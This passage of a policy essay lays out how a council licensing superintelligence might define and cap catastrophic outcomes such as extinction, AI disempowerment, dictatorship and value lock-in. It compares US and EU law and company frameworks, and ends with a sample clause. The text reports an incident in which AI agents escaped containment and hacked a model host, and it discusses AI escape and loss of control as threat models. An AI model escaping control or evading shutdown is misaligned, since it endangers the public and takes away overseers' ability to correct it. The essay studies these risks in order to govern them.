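| Lists it and also lowers V(G) | 10% against 8.2% | 15% against 7.9% | Both fail |

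In the second row, the futures in which people survive project A are worth about 94.7 on average, so the cap on extinction is 1 − 87/94.7, or 8.2%. The verdicts match those in the first row because the council counts lock-in exactly once. It would permit a project that is worse than the baseline if it ignored lock-in, and reject one that is better if it counted lock-in in both places.

The last mistake is easy to make when different people produce the two halves of the calculation. An economist asked to value the world after superintelligence might sensibly allow for some chance of dictatorship, while the safety assessors count the same chance against the budget. To prevent this, the council should tell the economist to assume that none of the listed outcomes happens.

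Although the first two methods give the same verdicts, listing the outcome is better for a public body. If lock-in is included in V(G), the cap differs from one project to the next, and critics have to search an estimate of the future's average value to find out what the council assumed about tyranny. A developer who made lock-in less likely would also get only a slightly higher cap, with no change in the risk counted against the project.

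## Writing the rule and estimating the probabilities

The council now has a list, weights and a cap, but it still needs wording that two assessors would read the same way. Several laws and company policies already define AI catastrophes, some with exact numbers, but they mostly govern what developers must test and disclose. None sets a limit on the total risk someone may take in building superintelligence.

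### How laws and companies define catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

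New York's lawmakers put the same definition into the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replacing an earlier one of their own, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

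The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety rules, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, require every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model). Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code lists many examples.

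| Outcome | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Counts, like any qualifying incident with more than 50 deaths | Counts through its causes, such as biological weapons |
| Permanent disempowerment | Counts only if it involves a qualifying incident | Counts in part, as loss of control over a model |
| Value lock-in | Does not count | Has no entry, though signatories consider whether a harm is reversible |
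| Extreme concentration of power | Counts only if it involves a qualifying incident | Appears among the examples |
| Astronomical suffering | Does not count | "Non-human welfare" appears among the examples |

The American laws are limited to "a single incident", which excludes gradual disempowerment because it consists of millions of small decisions. Loss of control in the European sense also excludes it if every AI still obeys its owner, even if that owner is a dictator.

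The American threshold is also far too low to define disaster in a budget. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an accident that killed 50, yet both fall into roughly the same category. A low threshold makes sense for a law about disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that current law sets no standard that a model must meet before its release.

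Even a disclosure rule can miss a warning if its threshold is based on harm. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But under the EU Code, a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework. A licensing council needs one definition for the outcomes it counts against the budget and a much broader one for the evidence its assessors must see.

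OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Californian figures, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities it tracks because they could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, to qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Value lock-in is severe and irreversible but would fail these criteria because nobody knows how to measure it in a model, and tyranny would fail because it is not novel. A company that has to test models needs something it can measure, but a council that borrowed these criteria would exclude some outcomes for being hard to measure, however bad they were. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety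 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their own frameworks. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) writes that leading developers generally test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or suddenly escape control. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk that these tests are not usually based on.

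### Sorting futures so that none counts twice

Assessors can avoid double counting by asking the same questions about every future in the same order and stopping as soon as the future fits an entry. They ask whether humans survive, then who rules, then whether people can undo the arrangement. The table uses an invented project, for which assessors have imagined 1,000 equally likely futures.

| Do humans survive? | Who makes the decisions that bind humanity? | Can people undo it? | Entry | Futures |
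|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Extinction | 4 |
| Yes | AI systems, or nobody | No | Permanent disempowerment | 6 |
| Yes | One person or a small group | No | Extreme concentration of power | 3 |
| Yes | People generally, except on one closed question | No | Value lock-in | 2 |
| Yes | Anyone | Yes | None | 985 |

Suppose a locked-in creed also exists in five of the six futures under AI rule and in all three dictatorships. If a separate team estimated each outcome, the lock-in team would report 10 futures. The disempowerment team would report nine, because a dictator disempowers everyone else. The four reports would add up to 26 futures, or 2.6%, although only 15 futures, or 1.5%, are bad. The project would fail a 2% threshold only because some futures were counted more than once.

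A future can also change category. A dictator might rule for 30 years before the AI systems take power and later let humanity die out. Assessors should classify such a future by its category at the end of the time limit, which in this case is extinction.

The last question is how the inhabitants fare. The answer affects the weight and determines whether the future also counts towards the separate cap on astronomical suffering. If an AI killed everyone and then ran trillions of tormented workers, assessors would record the extinction in the sum and the suffering under the cap. This would not be double counting, because assessors don't add the two figures together.

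### Time limits and signs of permanence

A probability means little without the period it covers. Suppose that a superintelligence, once running, has a 0.01% chance each year of causing extinction. The risk is about 0.1% over 10 years, just under 1% over 100 years and about 3% over 300 years. With a 1% threshold, the project passes easily over 10 years, barely passes over 100 and fails over 300.

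Greenblatt's limit of 300 years suits extinction. For the other outcomes, a sensible rule would count only those that begin within 100 years. Nobody can predict much about politics two centuries from now, and governments will make many decisions in the meantime that have nothing to do with the original permission.

Permanence is harder to define, because no one can watch a regime last for ever. The EU Code's description of irreversible harms includes changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This description is useful for ranking risks, but it would also cover a dictatorship that people could overthrow in a long war. Drafters could instead start from the ways past regimes have fallen and ask whether each is still possible.

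| How regimes have fallen | Sign that this can no longer happen |
|---|---|
| Foreigners invaded | No independent power has enough weapons or AI chips to resist |
| The leader died | AI systems would keep enforcing the leader's instructions |
| New technology helped opponents | The rulers decide who may do research |
| Soldiers and officials changed sides | Machines could carry out every essential order without human help |

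Assessors would treat the regime as permanent if all four signs were present. The same signs apply to rule by AI, except for the one about the leader's death. For a single closed question, such as whether digital minds are property, the only sign needed is that the AI systems enforcing the answer would ignore a lawful amendment.

A regime that showed all of these signs might still collapse for a reason nobody foresaw, so the rule would count some temporary tyrannies as permanent. That error is tolerable because the alternative is to ask assessors to predict the next million years. Any later check would need inspectors with access to the command systems, because the subjects of a regime like the one in Secret Lock-in could not see the signs.

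### Whose actions count

SB 53 counts a risk only if the model itself does something dangerous. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which might include a president's robot army if the Constitution turned out to allow one. Adopting either limit in a residual risk budget would be a serious mistake.

A budget should count any bad outcome that happens because the council gave permission, no matter who causes it. Examples include a chief executive using obedient AI to seize power, a thief stealing the model, and a rival state starting a nuclear war to stop the project. These outcomes count even if the developer cannot control thieves or foreign governments, because the council is deciding whether the world should take the risk, not whether the developer deserves blame. Dangers that would exist without that permission belong in the baseline.

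A superintelligence could escape before its developer released it, so a council should decide before training begins, and again before the developer makes the system more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

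### Three forms of rule

The council could use one weighted sum, a separate cap for each outcome, or a numerical cap for extinction and conditions on institutions for the other outcomes. Such conditions might require that no executive acting alone can command the AI systems, or that major laws on superintelligence contain reauthorisation clauses.

Three invented projects show how much the form of the rule matters. Under the first rule, the weighted sum of the probabilities must stay below 1%, with weights of 1 for extinction, 0.9 for disempowerment, 0.7 for concentration of power and 0.5 for lock-in. The second rule sets separate caps of 0.5% for extinction and 1% for each of the other outcomes. The third, mixed rule combines the same 0.5% cap on extinction with conditions on institutions. Projects A and B meet those conditions, but project C does not, because one executive can command all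 its AI systems.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Extreme concentration of power | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Value lock-in | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| One weighted sum | Passes at 0.91% | Fails at 2.08% | Passes at 0.97% |
| Separate caps | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Extinction cap and conditions | Fails | Passes | Fails |

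Project B has a 2.8% chance of ending in one of the four outcomes, almost three times the figure for A, yet it does better than A under both rules that cap extinction risk. Only the weighted sum accounts for B's combined risks. But the weighted sum also passes C, and that result depends on an estimated 0.9% chance of a coup, which is little more than a guess. If the real chance were 5%, C's weighted sum would be 3.84%.

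### How a rule fails and how the failure shows

Vague terms make estimates impossible to compare. Scher and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both phrases leave it unclear whether a comfortable dictatorship counts. The council can detect this problem before anyone estimates a probability by giving two panels the same written scenarios and asking them to assign each one to an entry. If the panels disagree, the wording is at fault. Conditions on institutions are especially likely to fail this test, because people can interpret phrases such as "meaningful oversight" generously.

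Assessors might also lower their estimates to get a project under the cap. Suppose a project's weighted sum is 1.04%. Lowering the chance of a coup from 1% to 0.9% would reduce the total to 0.97%, and nobody could prove the lower estimate wrong. A weighted sum is the most vulnerable to this because changing one uncertain estimate can bring the total under the cap. There would also be too few applications for a statistical pattern to reveal it. The council could have assessors submit sealed estimates before they learn how close the project is to the cap, and require them to explain any estimate they later lower.

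A developer could also move risk into an outcome that does not count. It might guard against an AI takeover by giving one executive complete control of every system, which cuts the risk of disempowerment from 0.8% to 0.2% but raises the risk of dictatorship from 0.2% to 0.8%. If dictatorship is not on the list, the project appears four times as safe. To catch this, assessors should account for all possible futures, including a line for bad ones that fit no other entry. If the counted risk falls but the chance of a good future does not rise, the risk has only moved. The mixed rule is vulnerable because a developer can satisfy every condition on paper while the danger remains. Inspectors should be suspicious if every applicant passes or if nobody has tested a shutdown without warning the operators.

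At the other extreme, the list might grow so long that no project passes. Separate caps make this worse because each one is another chance to fail by mistake. If estimation errors gave a safe project a 10% chance of failing each cap, and the errors were independent, it would have a 41% chance of failing at least one of five caps and an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20. Drafters can check for this by applying the rule to the safest project they can imagine. If even that project fails, the rule is in effect a permanent ban, and they should defend it as one.

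### How far anyone can estimate the softer outcomes

Forecasters disagree widely even about relatively clear outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics' estimate, even though the definition left out stable dictatorships, which are harder to define. Estimates for the less clear outcomes have even less evidence behind them.

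The method of combining such estimates can decide whether a project passes. The ordinary average of the two groups' figures, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Under a 5% cap, the project passes only if the geometric mean is used. If the council thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is correct because it gives the overall chance of disaster. Drafters should write the method into the rule so that nobody can choose it after seeing the estimates.

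The EU Code lets companies describe a risk without numbers, by calling it "moderate" or "critical" or by placing it on a grid of likelihood and impact. These labels reflect how little anyone knows, but assessors cannot add "moderate" to "unlikely" and compare the result with 1%. A numerical budget should still copy the Code's requirement that companies leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get round, and the poor record of similar assessments.

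Experience in other industries offers limited help. OpenAI aims to develop safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Companies are still working out the narrower questions in the EU Code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the Code's signatories discussed how to forecast future capabilities and identify scenarios of manipulation.

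Assessors can make some progress by breaking an outcome into steps. Chin does this by tracing each danger from a hazard, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon, through an event, such as the weapon's release, to the harm that follows. For a coup, assessors might give a 20% chance that one executive gains exclusive access to the AI, a 10% chance that this person attempts a coup, a 40% chance that it succeeds, and a 20% chance that it leads to permanent control of the world. The result is

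$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.16\%$$

If every step were twice as likely, the total would be 16 times as high, or 2.56%. The total is therefore unreliable, and the assessors may also have missed other routes. But breaking up the problem helps them decide which steps to investigate. If inspectors could establish that the chance of exclusive access was 1%, the estimated risk from this route would fall twentyfold, whatever the other numbers were.

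The council should therefore combine two of the forms. It should require the conditions on institutions to be met before a developer can apply, then count the remaining risk in the weighted sum. The council would rely mainly on the conditions where the probability estimates are weakest. Including the sum would stop a developer from treating a satisfied condition as proof that no danger remains.

### A sample clause

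*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against defining outcomes, because the meaning of human extinction will not change with the next model. California's legislators seem to have drawn a similar line. In AGORA's text, a state department must review each year which models and developers the law covers, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

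The figures in the following clause are placeholders. The real cap would come from a comparison with the baseline, and the weights from a citizens' assembly.

1. The council may permit a developer to train a superintelligence only if the weighted sum of the project's risks, plus a safety margin of 0.2 percentage points, is below 1%.
2. Assessors shall place each possible future under the first entry that fits:
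   - Extinction (weight 1): within 300 years, fewer than 5,000 people remain alive, for reasons other than their own free choice.
   - Permanent disempowerment (weight 0.9): within 100 years, AI systems or nobody controls the decisions that bind humanity, and people cannot take control back.
   - Extreme concentration of power (weight 0.7): within 100 years, one person or a small group controls those decisions, and nobody else can check or remove them.
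   - Value lock-in (weight 0.5): within 100 years, people can no longer change the answer to a question on which a mistake could destroy more than half the value of a good future.
3. Assessors shall judge what people "cannot" do by the signs of permanence in the schedule.
4. An outcome counts if it happens because the council permitted the project, whoever causes it and whether or not they act lawfully.
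5. The project must not raise the chance of astronomical suffering by more than 0.01 percentage points above the baseline.
6. A developer may apply only after inspectors confirm that no single person can command its AI systems, that its operators have passed an unannounced shutdown drill within the past year, and that independent researchers can examine the systems.
7. Each assessor shall submit sealed estimates before seeing anyone else's, and the council shall use the ordinary average.
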